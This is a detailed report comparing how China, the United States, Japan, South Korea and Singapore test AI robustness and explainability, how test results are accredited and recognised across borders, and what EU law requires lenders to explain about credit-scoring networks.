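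China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Few of China's AI standards are mandatory. Those that are include GB 45438-2025, which requires labels on AI-generated content, and some vehicle standards, but none sets a general test of robustness or explainability for neural networks.

China's main recommended standard on attacks is GB/T 42888-2023. The country's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued it in 2023 under the title *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms*. It took effect in March 2024 and covers an algorithm from design to retirement. Assessors prepare, write a plan, carry it out, draw conclusions and report. The standard is voluntary, but regulators can use it as a reference for their own assessments, which gives companies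 a reason to follow it. Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all helped write the draft, Shangguan, Hu and colleagues' *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), so critics of Europe's committees could make the same complaint about influence here.

A second national standard, GB/T 45225-2025, covers the evaluation of deep-learning algorithms. Its indicators for attacks include how closely someone can copy a network and how many queries a successful attack takes on average. (Two other recommended standards from 2025 concern generative systems: GB/T 45654 on the security of generative services, and GB/T 45288.2 on metrics for large models.)

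### Test steps from Sichuan

The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association's standard, *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025), shows how testers might apply these indicators. It builds on both national standards, took effect on 29 December 2025, and describes two kinds of attack test.

| Phase | White-box test: testers can see everything inside the network | Black-box test: testers see only inputs and outputs |
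|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Load the test data; rebuild the network with its trained weights | Study the interface; build a test set |
| Attack | Choose the loss function, which measures the network's error; calculate its gradients; use them to alter the inputs | Alter the inputs by rules of thumb or by repeated queries |
| Evaluation | Run the network on the altered inputs, record the outputs and calculate the indicators | The same |

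Developers of classification networks must run both a gradient attack and a black-box test. This is better than the international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, under which one gradient attack is enough, because the black-box test may expose a network that resists only gradient attacks.

The association gives example thresholds for four security levels, which evaluators can change to suit the use:

| Indicator | Basic | Standard | Enhanced | Strict |
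|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attack samples that succeed | Over 30% | At most 30% | At most 10% | At most 5% |
| Share of answers on which a copy agrees with the original | Over 30% | At most 30% | At most 10% | At most 5% |
| Average queries per successful attack | Under 5 | At least 5 | At least 10 | At least 30 |

Every network meets the basic level, even one that every attack fools. Whether it reaches a higher level depends on the attack used. In the earlier example, FGSM fooled a network on 300 of 1,000 images and PGD fooled it on 600, so the network would be "standard" under FGSM and "basic" under PGD.

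The query threshold looks far too low. The association intends the strict level for uses such as national security and the military, but a simple script can send 30 queries in seconds.

The copying indicator has the opposite problem, because an accurate classifier can hardly score well on it. Suppose two companies independently train networks that each label 96% of the same road images correctly. Both networks must be right on at least 92% of the images, so they agree on at least that many without any copying. If testers used one network as the "copy" of the other, the original would get the basic level. The indicator would measure copying better if testers subtracted the agreement that an independently trained network reaches.

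An example in an annex combines a text generator's results on the indicators into one score, which makes the levels inconsistent. If the generator refuses 80% of harmful requests and a copy matches 20% of its answers, it is at the standard level on both indicators. But the example's method converts each result to a score of 80, so the average is also 80. Any combined score of 75 or more counts as strict.

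The explainability requirement has no indicator. Developers should make the algorithm as explainable as possible, and assessors check this with unspecified tools and case studies.

### The central bank's numbers

The most specific Chinese tests are in JR/T 0221-2021, the People's Bank of China's *Evaluation specification of artificial intelligence algorithm in financial application*. The central bank sets stricter limits for AI systems that involve funds than for those that do not. Assessors read documents, inspect the system, interview staff and attack the algorithm.

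| Test | Limit where funds are involved | Limit for other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Best attack's success rate within 10 points of the rate the institution planned to tolerate | The same |
| Physical adversarial examples, added to the test set in a proportion of 10% | Accuracy changes by at most 5 points | At most 7 points |
| Imitation samples, added in the same proportion | At most 7 points | At most 9 points |
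| AUC of a yes-or-no classifier | At least 0.75 | At least 0.65 |
| Difference in AUC between development and live use | At most 0.1 | The same |

The rule on adversarial examples lists four attacks: FGSM, DeepFool, C&W and JSMA. C&W is much stronger than FGSM, and the limit applies to the highest success rate of any attack, so a low rate from a weak attack cannot offset a high rate from a strong one. This is a clear improvement on the international draft. But the central bank does not specify the size of the perturbation, and a tester who allows only tiny changes to each image will find few adversarial examples.

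The formula is also faulty, because it limits the difference between the planned and measured attack success rates in both directions. If a bank plans to tolerate a success rate of 30% and the best attack achieves 15%, the network fails because of the 15-point difference, even though it is more robust than planned. A bank that planned for 85% and measured 90% would pass, provided that experts had accepted 85% as adequate for the business. Assessors probably ignore the first result, but the second shows how much passing depends on the experts' judgment.

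The limits for physical attacks and imitation are weaker than they look, because most of the test set is still clean. Suppose a face-recognition network gets 960 of 1,000 clean images right (96%), and the testers add 100 pictures of people wearing patterned glasses meant to fool it. To stay within 5 points, the network must get 91% of the 1,100 images right, or 1,001. It can therefore pass with only 41 of the 100 attack images right and be fooled by the other 59. Under the looser limit that applies where no funds are involved, it can be fooled by 81.

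In this example, the network cannot fail the test for imitation samples in uses that don't involve funds. Even if all 100 samples fool it, its accuracy is 960 out of 1,100, or 87.3%. That is a fall of 8.7 points, which is within the limit of 9. The same is true of any network with an accuracy of 99% or less on ordinary images. Assessors could fix this by reporting accuracy on the 100 attack samples alone, without changing the experiment.

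Comparing a model's performance in development with its performance in live use is the most useful of these tests. It measures robustness to the changes that occur after launch, including those nobody thought to simulate, such as a new web form. The limit is loose, since an AUC can fall from 0.90 to 0.80 and still pass. A lender may also have to wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default.

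### Choosing three explanations out of six

For explainability, JR/T 0221 sets a number of methods instead of a score. A company that uses deep learning must first explain why it needs to. This comes close to making interpretable models the default, although the company does not have to build a simpler model for comparison.

Next, the system has to offer explanations from a list of six methods that work on any model:

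- A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one or two features.
- Individual conditional expectation draws a separate curve for each person.
- Accumulated local effects add up small changes in the prediction, which avoids unrealistic combinations of features.
- A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the whole network.
- A local surrogate imitates it near one case.
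- Shapley values divide a prediction among its features.

Systems that involve funds need three of these methods, and others need one. A second list covers methods based on examples: counterfactuals, typical and atypical cases, and the training cases that most influenced the model. Systems that involve funds need two methods from this list, and others need one.

Requiring several methods is sensible because different methods reveal different faults, but a bank can choose three that all miss the same one. If a postcode raises the risk for half the applicants and lowers it equally for the other half, as in the earlier example, a partial dependence plot and accumulated local effects can both show a flat line, and a simple global surrogate can also miss the effect. Individual curves would reveal it, but the bank does not have to draw them.

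The central bank also focuses more on whether the methods are present than on whether they accurately reflect the model. It proposes measuring how well a global surrogate matches the original network with R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. It sets no minimum, so a surrogate with an R² of 0.4 would count.

Before modelling, the standard requires developers to show that they can detect missing and abnormal values. This check would protect the nurse whose skipped job question became a 0. It applies to regression and decision trees, but the standard exempts deep learning and ensembles (models that combine many simpler ones) from this whole stage. The exemption seems to be a mistake, because a blank field can mislead a neural network just as badly, and the network's owner is less likely to notice.

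### What YD/T 7173-2026 adds

China's newest standard on the subject, YD/T 7173-2026, covers managing the risks of AI systems in any industry. The industry ministry approved it in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 November. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. As Song Jie (2026) reports in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, the standard requires AI systems to be able to control risks in eight areas: reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and accountability.

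Developers and users of AI identify risks from a checklist and grade each one as severe, high, medium or low. For example, a small financial loss is a low risk and a halt to an organisation's key business is a severe one. If a risk is unacceptable, the organisation also has to classify it as a major, moderate or general hazard.

Because explainability is included, a company can no longer conform by managing only security and privacy. But the word "reliability" may mislead engineers who know it from ISO/IEC 25059, where it includes robustness. Song uses it for value alignment, which makes harmful or inappropriate output less likely, so a road camera can meet the requirement and still miss pedestrians in fog.

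Accountability requires a way to audit models, including independent checks of how the system runs and what it produces. These checks could matter more than the list of eight areas, because an outside auditor has less reason to choose an easy test. The academy plans trials in fields such as finance and healthcare, and the central bank's tests could supply some of the missing detail there.

### Why NIST's documents are voluntary

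In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the main documents on testing AI. NIST is a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI companies. In 2020 Congress instructed it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published as the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

Other authorities can still attach consequences to NIST's guidance. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some companies that discover their own violations if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Bank supervisors have their own guidance on models.

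The framework has four functions. An organisation governs its AI work by assigning responsibility, maps the setting in which a system will operate, measures the risks and manages them. Robustness falls mainly under measuring, where the organisation shows that its system is valid and reliable and documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. For the road camera, the organisation might state that the tests covered rain but not snow.

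NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", a definition it takes from TS 5723, the general trustworthiness vocabulary. This is a more realistic goal than the "any circumstances" of ISO/IEC 22989, but it makes the choice of circumstances even more important. NIST's framework leaves that choice to the organisation, along with how much risk to accept.

NIST's best-known text on explanations is *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), which Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021. Applied to the lender's network, the principles look like this:

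| Principle | What it means for a rejected applicant |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for the result |
| Meaningful | She can understand them |
| Explanation accuracy | They correctly reflect why the network rejected her |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough |

The third principle is stricter than ISO/IEC TS 6254, because it rules out a justification that played no part in the decision.

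The fourth principle connects explanations with robustness. A system that follows it would flag a blank job field as unfamiliar input instead of giving an explanation, even a faithful one, for a bad prediction. A network's confidence alone is a poor way to detect such input, because it can be very high even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The principles set no pass mark, so a lender that adopts them still has to choose its own tests, such as deletion tests to check whether explanations are accurate and trials to check whether applicants understand them.

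### Naming an attack, and carrying it out

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared vocabulary for attacks. It classifies them by the stage of the life cycle at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign to make a finished network misread it can change the scene but not the software, and probably knows little about the network. Slipping false labels into the training data happens much earlier and requires different access.

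A buyer can use these categories to see what a figure such as "95% robust" leaves out. If the supplier tested the model against an attacker who can only send queries, the figure does not apply to an attacker who has stolen the weights. The German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, includes a similar analysis in its procedure, whereas the taxonomy contains no procedure. NIST has a separate free tool, Dioptra, that developers can use to run attacks and measure the loss of performance, but like the taxonomy, it sets no limit on that loss.

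NIST has started work on more general test methods. In July 2025 it published an outline of a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A zero draft is a text that NIST prepares with public comments and then gives to a standards body as a starting point. NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests in early 2026, but it covers only language models. Until a standards body finishes a document based on the zero draft, an American manufacturer that wants detailed requirements for testing an image network will mostly have to use the international series.

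### What has changed in Washington?

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025. That June, the Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. It also called for research into interpretability and robustness and for more work on evaluating AI, so the technical side of NIST's work kept its political support.

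A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This could weaken one of the few ways NIST's voluntary documents gain legal effect, since following them is less useful as a legal defence if the state law is struck down.

The federal government does require tests of the AI it uses itself. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. AI is high-impact if, for example, its output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to comply.

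### Japan: levels of quality

AIST, a Japanese public research institute, first published the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in 2020. Developers who follow it first set a level for each quality that users notice, such as avoiding harm, performing well and treating people fairly. The level for avoiding harm depends on how serious an accident could be and whether a person could prevent it. A camera system that brakes a car by itself therefore needs a higher level than one that only warns the driver.

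The level then determines how thoroughly developers have to check internal qualities, including the coverage of the data and the correctness and stability of the trained model. Stability here means that the model also behaves as expected on inputs that differ from its training data. This is closer to robustness than to what the international draft calls stability.

The guideline is especially useful for choosing combinations of conditions, which the international draft describes only as "meaningful". Developers list the relevant attributes and their values, then decide which combinations the data must cover. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and two states of the lens make 24 combinations. Pairwise coverage, a common software testing method, includes every pair of values at least once and needs only 12 cases. It can miss a fault that appears only when fog, darkness and a scratched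 lens occur together, so a developer of a braking system would have good reason to cover all 24.

### South Korea: a duty to explain, and a voluntary certificate

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loans and job applicants. Companies that provide such a system need a plan for managing risks and for human oversight. They also need a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as this is technically feasible.

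That last condition weakens the duty. A lender can explain a scorecard more fully than a network with millions of weights, so companies that choose more opaque models have to explain less. Regulators could prevent this by counting post-hoc methods as feasible, since a lender can check a counterfactual on any network.

The Act leaves testing largely to certification. Private bodies verify and certify AI with government support. The Telecommunications Technology Association has offered one such certificate, CAT, since before the Act took effect. Companies with high-impact systems are supposed to try to obtain a certificate beforehand, and public bodies that buy high-impact AI must prioritize certified products. A supplier to hospitals or schools therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to apply than a private lender does.

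### Singapore: software anyone can run

Singapore provides a free toolkit, AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022 and made open-source in 2023. It combines a questionnaire about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. A company can run the toolkit on its own computers without sharing its model or data.

For explainability, the toolkit calculates Shapley values with SHAP and plots partial dependence and accumulated local effects. These methods overlap with those on the Chinese central bank's list and can miss the same postcode effect, although individual applicants' Shapley values should reveal it. The toolkit does not show whether the explanations help anyone.

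For robustness, it can add fog, rain, blur or noise to images and compare accuracy before and after. It can also use a boundary attack, which needs only the network's answers. The attack starts from an input the network already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. Because the attack uses no gradients, rounding the pixel values does not stop it.

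The attack begins with a wrong answer, so it almost always ends with one, even on a robust network. The important figure is therefore the distance between the final input and the original. A wrong answer shows that the network is fragile if the two inputs look identical, but not if the "pedestrian" has visibly turned into a bus. A report that gives only the accuracy on the attacked inputs could make a robust network look fragile.

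### Who runs the test, and what follows from a failure?

| Country and instrument | Who runs the test | Numerical limit | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: JR/T 0221 | Financial institution, supplier or outside assessor | Yes, for attacks and accuracy | An algorithm that fails on security should not go into use; the standard sets no penalty |
| United States: NIST's framework | The organisation itself or a tester it hires | No | Nothing directly |
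| United States: M-25-21 | Federal agency | No | The agency has to stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required practices, unless it grants a waiver |
| Japan: AIST's guideline | Developer, or a tester it hires | Levels, but no general limit on errors | Nothing by law; a customer can enforce a level by contract |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | The company, or a private certifier | No | No certificate, and no priority in public purchasing |
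| Singapore: AI Verify | The company, or a tester it hires | No | A poor result in the report |

South Korea can also fine a company over a poor explanation, but only if the company ignores an order from the ministry in charge to correct the problem. The fine can reach 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A large bank could pay the maximum fine far more easily than it could replace its credit model, so public purchasing is probably the stronger incentive.

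The American memorandum has the most direct consequence, because an agency that skips required practices such as testing has to switch its system off. But the memorandum does not define how large a drop in accuracy is too large, so an agency that finds that accuracy drops 30 points in fog has to decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

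## Does a test passed in one country count in another?

Suppose a laboratory in Munich tests a camera that watches a pedestrian crossing and keeps the traffic lights red while anyone is on the road. In simulated fog, the accuracy of the camera's neural network falls by 6 points. The manufacturer wants to sell the camera in several countries without repeating the test. This is easiest if the other countries define robustness in the same way, use the same test method, trust the laboratory, and have legally agreed to recognise its findings. For neural networks, countries largely share the definitions, and a worldwide system accredits laboratories. But countries don't share a method for testing robustness, and no agreement between governments appears to cover such tests.

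### The same words, but not the same test

Engineers abroad would understand "robustness" in the Munich report, because most national texts take the word from ISO/IEC documents, but they might not know exactly what the laboratory tested. If the camera also has a radar that finds pedestrians in fog, the network alone could lose 6 points while the whole camera loses 1, and both figures would be correct. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a proposal for an international standard on describing AI systems for assessment, current descriptions vary in structure, terminology and detail, which makes it harder to compare results across jurisdictions. The standard would specify the minimum a description must contain.

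An identical method would also have to specify the details that change the result, such as the density of the fog. The draft on statistical tests, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, leaves these to the organisation. Even if every country adopted it word for word, one laboratory could use thin fog and report a fall of 2 points, while another used dense fog and reported 12 for the same camera. ETUC lists a proposed standard, NP 26582, on assessing an AI system's functional correctness. It would probably cover the camera's accuracy in clear weather but not the fall in fog, because it builds on ISO/IEC 25059, which keeps robustness separate from functional correctness.

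### Who vouches for the laboratory?

Foreign buyers can rarely judge a Munich laboratory, so they rely on accreditation, a formal check that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies evaluate each other so that each can rely on the others' decisions. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has run this system worldwide, replacing separate organisations for laboratories (ILAC) and certifiers (IAF). UKAS, the British accreditation body, states the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

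That slogan is slightly overstated. IAF called certificates "equally reliable" if the certifiers conform to the same standard, and "equivalent" if the certified products or management systems conform to the same standard. Two certifiers of road cameras could already issue equally reliable robustness certificates, but the certificates would not be equivalent, because there is no common product standard to certify the cameras against.

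Accreditation also covers only particular kinds of work, and so far little of it concerns neural networks. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* describes a French laboratory accredited for biometrics, digital identity and cybersecurity, which would not cover testing whether a network detects pedestrians in fog. In the United States, ANAB (2026) accredited an NVIDIA laboratory in June, the first ANAB has accredited for the safety of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. The laboratory inspects systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's Halos products, so NVIDIA has a commercial interest in good results. ANAB checked the laboratory's impartiality, but a foreign buyer might still prefer a laboratory without that interest.

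ANAB used ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The French laboratory's standard, ISO/IEC 17025, suits a fog test better because it is for laboratories that take measurements. It requires them to evaluate their measurement uncertainty and, if they declare a pass or a failure, to state the rule they applied. In the earlier fog example, a 5-point limit fell within the margin of error, so the laboratory would have to explain how it treats borderline results. Accreditation could therefore make up for the lack of such rules in DIS 24029-3.

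Singapore accredits AI testers directly. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) explains that companies had trouble finding capable testers because no clear definition of a qualified tester existed. The AI Verify Foundation has since accredited its first firms. This accreditation, which the foundation itself grants under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, helps customers choose a tester but does not oblige foreign regulators to accept the results.

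### A certified company is not a tested network

Organisations can already be certified against one international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk controls and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit these systems (ISO, 2025). Because organisations and auditors follow common rules, a certificate from one country is fairly easy to understand in another.

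But a buyer can't learn from the certificate how a given network behaves. Two manufacturers could both pass the audit even if one's camera lost 6 points in fog and the other's lost 40, provided each had assessed the risk, set a limit, recorded the result and followed its own procedures.

After a pilot that assessed both organisations and individual AI products, the Standards Council of Canada similarly concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). For higher-risk uses, the Council recommends adding schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as the food industry does.

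The Munich report applies to only one version of the network. A company with a management system is more likely to repeat the test after an update, so a buyer has good reason to ask for both the certificate and the report.

European standards bodies are adopting both texts, and the enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) ran from August to October. However, ETUC reports that ISO/IEC 42001 is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so certification to it would not give a company a presumption of conformity.

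### Certifying the product

Attempts to certify networks themselves are at an earlier stage. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) proposed a certification process and audit catalogue for the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria. They limited it to low-risk uses of supervised learning, and thought certification of fully autonomous robots working alongside people was still some time away. This limit was cautious, but it excluded the products for which buyers most need a certificate.

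ISO/IEC 42007 is a guide for governments, industry bodies and others that want to set up a certification scheme. It is still a draft; DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists a version from August, with comments open until 3 November. An early working draft, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), lets the scheme's owner choose which systems to cover, which of 25 listed properties to assess (including robustness and explainability), and who may carry out the tests. The owner should also state whether the scheme accepts earlier results, so a new scheme could accept the Munich report if the test met its requirements. The committee may have changed the text since that working draft.

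The 2024 draft let laboratories show their competence through accreditation, peer assessment or self-declaration, so two schemes could both follow the guidance even if only one required accredited laboratories. The drafters had also not decided how much a supplier could patch a certified system before it needed a new assessment. This matters for neural networks because a retrained version can behave quite differently in conditions such as fog. The drafters also disagreed about whether to combine certificates for management systems with certificates for the AI systems themselves. Some favored this, while others objected that a company sets its own management objectives, which may fall short of what outsiders would accept.

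According to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, the European project prEN 18285 will set out procedures for showing that a system meets the AI Act, either through the provider's own checks or with a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by an EU country. DIN opened the project in October 2024, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026. The standard should make the European procedure clearer, but it will not oblige countries outside the EU to accept the result.

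### Who has to accept the fog report?

The worldwide accreditation arrangement binds only accreditation bodies, but a government can choose to rely on it by citing it in a law. Inside the EU, Regulation 765/2008 makes national authorities recognise accreditation from other member states. Recognition between the EU and other countries requires a mutual recognition agreement. The EU and the United States have had one since 1998 for products such as telecoms equipment, but it does not cover the robustness of neural networks. The AI Act would let assessors from outside the EU act as notified bodies if their country had an agreement with the EU and they met equivalent requirements.

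The table shows what the manufacturer of the crossing camera would face in five places. (For a camera inside a car, vehicle type approval would matter more.)

| Place and document | Legal force | Method prescribed | Who sets the threshold | Who may test | Foreign results accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027, if the camera counts as a safety component for road traffic | None yet | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, or a laboratory it chooses | Yes, as part of the manufacturer's own evidence |
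| China: GB/T 42888-2023 | Voluntary, unless a law, contract or public declaration makes it binding | Assessment steps, mainly for security | Organisation or its assessor | Developer or outside assessor | A private buyer can accept them; official uses may need a laboratory with Chinese approval |
| United States: M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | Testing before use, with no set method | Agency | Agency, or a tester it relies on | The agency decides |
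| Russia: GOST R 70462.1-2022 | Voluntary | None; it describes the options | Manufacturer or customer | Anyone | The customer decides |
| India: TEC's planned robustness standard | None yet; TEC proposed a voluntary standard | Not published | Not known | Not known; possibly the company itself | No rule yet |

In the EU, the manufacturer could put the Munich report in its technical documentation and use it for the robustness figures in the instructions. A supervisor could still reject a 6-point fall.

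China's general rules for laboratories could be an obstacle if an authority wanted official proof. According to the Jiangsu Administration for Market Regulation, state approval for testing bodies lasts six years, and foreign investors can apply through a laboratory legally established in China. The Munich laboratory might therefore need a Chinese branch. China's accreditation body, CNAS, takes part in international recognition. Its *Rules for the Use of Accreditation Symbols and Claims of Accreditation* (2023) covers a joint mark for this. But accreditation is separate from state approval, so a laboratory with the mark may still lack the approval.

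An American agency would have to judge whether the Munich images resemble its own crossings. The memorandum does not apply to cities, which run most traffic lights. In Russia, citing the national overview would add little to the report. An Indian road authority could write the Munich result into a purchase contract today, but another could reject it.

### What a crosswalk establishes

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items in one framework with related items in another. Singapore and NIST produced one in 2023 for AI Verify and NIST's risk framework, and another in 2025 for generative AI. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said the mapping will make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries.

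The crosswalks can save paperwork. A company that has recorded a fog test under AI Verify's robustness heading can use them to find where the same record is useful in NIST's framework. But the crosswalks do not show that a test passed in one country would also be passed in the other. Both frameworks let the organisation decide how large a fall in performance is acceptable, so there is no common limit. NIST's framework is also voluntary, so "obligations" is too strong a word for its contents.

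### The World Trade Organization's rule

Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, including those close to completion. Members can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. A regulation that serves such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

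The rule has worked in at least one well-known case. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, although an international food standard allowed related fish to be sold under that name with a qualifier such as "Pacific". Peru complained and won in 2002. To win, Peru had to show that the international standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve the EU's aims, including protecting consumers from confusion.

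A similar complaint about robustness would be harder to win. A country could use DIS 24029-3 as a basis and still set its own limit on how much performance may fall in fog. Article 2.4 also applies only to mandatory product regulations. Europe's harmonised standards are voluntary and come under a separate code with a similar rule. A foreign company that scores loan applicants over the internet is probably selling a service, which other trade rules cover.

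Under the same agreement, members should accept foreign test results "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ, provided they are satisfied that the results give equivalent assurance. The importing country makes that decision, so its regulator can still ask for another test if it doubts the Munich laboratory's fog test.

### One global test or several?

Ilona Pawlowska-Kurzweg, an expert at the German accreditation body DAkkS, argues that conformity assessment for AI must be standardised worldwide to ensure trust and security. TechNode Global reports that Singapore supports ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a planned series on testing AI, arguing that a common approach makes results reproducible and comparable. Singapore's testing sandbox has a similar aim, and Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* contrasts the sandbox's shared benchmarks with fragmented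 national rules. A common test would help small manufacturers most, since large companies can more easily pay for separate tests in several countries.

The European Commission also prefers international standards, but asks for European ones where the international texts do not match the AI Act. Some differences also have good technical reasons. A test result from fog in Germany may be a poor guide to performance in dust in Rajasthan or snow in Siberia. Different tests also catch different faults. If each of five tests had an independent 60% chance of exposing a fault, at least one would expose it 99% of the time, whereas a single global test with the same chance would leave it undetected in every country 40% of the time. It may also be too early to settle on one test. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* warns that, in such a young market, standards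 for certifying assurance could be too static.

The best arrangement is probably a common procedure and report format, with each country choosing its own conditions and limits. The Munich laboratory would describe the system it tested and publish the number of errors at several fog densities, with the margin of error. A country with a limit of 8 points could then accept the camera, and one with a limit of 3 could reject it, without repeating the test. India could ask for an added dust test, which an accredited laboratory in any country could run with suitable Indian images.

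## What is required of networks that predict outcomes for people and machines?

Lenders, hospitals and factories use neural networks for predictive analytics, which means predicting events such as a loan default, an infection or a breakdown. The inputs are mostly tables and time series (measurements in order of time) rather than pictures, so the crossing camera's fog test has no direct equivalent. Testers have to choose other perturbations, and the most serious problem is usually one that no perturbation can reproduce.

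### Why a table needs different tests from a photograph

A tiny change to every pixel doesn't alter what a photograph shows, and testers can confirm this by looking. It is harder to change a row in a lender's table slightly without changing its meaning. The columns have different units, so the significance of a change of 0.01 depends on whether it is in euros or years. Categories such as "tenant" have no numerical value to adjust by 1%. Columns also depend on each other, so changing one alone can produce an applicant who could not exist. Even a small rise in debt may justify a different decision if the applicant would then owe more than they can repay.

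Useful perturbations copy problems that occur in real records, such as a blank stored as 0, a monthly income entered as a yearly one, or a category that a new form splits in two. For time series, they also copy gaps, late readings and sensors that slowly lose their calibration.

A network can pass all these tests and still go wrong because the world has changed. For inputs x and an outcome y,

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

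Data drift changes P(x), the mix of inputs, while concept drift changes P(y | x), how likely each outcome is for a given input. For example, borrowers with a certain income and certain debts might default 4% of the time in a good year and 8% of the time in a recession. Their applications look the same in both years, so the network's prediction stays at 4%, which is half the true risk in the recession. A network that detects pedestrians wouldn't have this problem, because pedestrians look much the same in a recession.

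Lenders often watch for data drift with the population stability index. They sort a column's values into bands and add up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over the bands, where e is a band's share of the development data and a is its share now. In the case of the nurse who skipped the job question, the new web form might raise the share of applicants with 0 years in their job from 2% to 12%. The index is then

0.10 × ln(0.12/0.02) − 0.10 × ln(0.88/0.98) ≈ 0.19.

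A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the value exceeds 0.1 and to act when it exceeds 0.25. The lender could notice the fault within weeks, before anyone had defaulted. In the recession example, however, the index is 0. Concept drift can be detected only from outcomes, which a lender may wait a year to see.

Developers can get some warning of drift from an out-of-time test, in which they train the network on data from, say, 2021 to 2023 and test it on data from 2024. If they instead split all four years at random, the network trains on data from the same months it is tested on, and the result hides any drift.

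### What must a European lender explain?

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are for detecting fraud. A network that scores only companies falls outside this category. Providers of some systems listed as high-risk can argue that their product poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring does. The Act's duties for credit scoring start in December 2027, but data-protection law already applies.

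The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person consents. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument that the agency only calculates a score and the bank makes the decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. This closed a gap, because a bank often doesn't know how the agency reached the score.

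The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested her credit was good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to receive her data, the formula and the value given to each factor, as well as a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so she could check the calculation.

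The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the company used, however complex the system is. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

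The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a justification that played no part in the decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act probably rules it out too. Counterfactuals fit the judgment well, but one may not be enough, because "With debts below €6,000, you would have got the loan" can be true even if the applicant's postcode also counted against her. A safer explanation would list the data used and add one or two counterfactuals. A lender can produce this for a neural network almost as easily as for a scorecard.

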